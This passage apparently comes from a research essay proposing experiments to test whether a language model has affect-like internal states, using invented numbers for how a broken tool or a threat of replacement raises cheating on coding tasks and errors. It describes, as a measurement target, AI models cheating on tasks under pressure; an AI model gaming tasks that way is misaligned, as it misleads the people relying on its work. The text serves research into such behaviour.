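If a single internal state produces these effects, the effect of cause i on behaviour j should be a(i) × b(j), where a(i) is how much the cause changes the state and b(j) is how much the state changes the behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broken tool raises cheating on a later coding task by 8 percentage points and careless errors in a later translation by 4. If a threatening message raises cheating by 4 points, it should then raise translation errors by 2. With ten causes and ten behaviours, 19 numbers would predict all 100 effects. If the model is instead reproducing patterns from its training text, there is no reason to expect this regularity, since each effect would depend on what usually follows such text.

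The pattern alone wouldn't be enough, because a shift in persona or general disruption by distracting text could also produce it. Researchers would have to hold the model's position on the Assistant Axis steady and include unemotional texts of equal length, like the cookie passage. They would then reset the emotion readings to their neutral values while leaving the emotional text in the prompt. If all the effects shrank together, they would depend on a shared internal state that a researcher couldn't have identified from the wording alone.

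Further versions of the experiment would test the other criteria:

- To test ownership, give the same misfortune to a fictional character in a story the model is writing, then set the model an unrelated task. If the story raises cheating as much as the model's own failed attempts do, the effect comes from emotional content in the text and not from a state of the model's own.
- For persistence, put several thousand tokens of routine work between the misfortune and the task.
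- To look for regulation, raise the "desperate" reading by steering, stop, and check whether the model brings it down faster than it recovers from a random vector of the same length.

Coda-Forno and colleagues made a first attempt at this kind of prediction by using a model's score on an anxiety questionnaire to predict its answers on an unrelated test. The score improved the predictions only slightly, and it came from the model's own reports instead of its activations.

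A broken tool or a threat of replacement is a much stronger event than a remark in a prompt about someone's career, so even if a model has an affect-like state, the remark might barely change it. The state would help explain the remark's effect only if the remark changed it enough to account for the small differences in accuracy.
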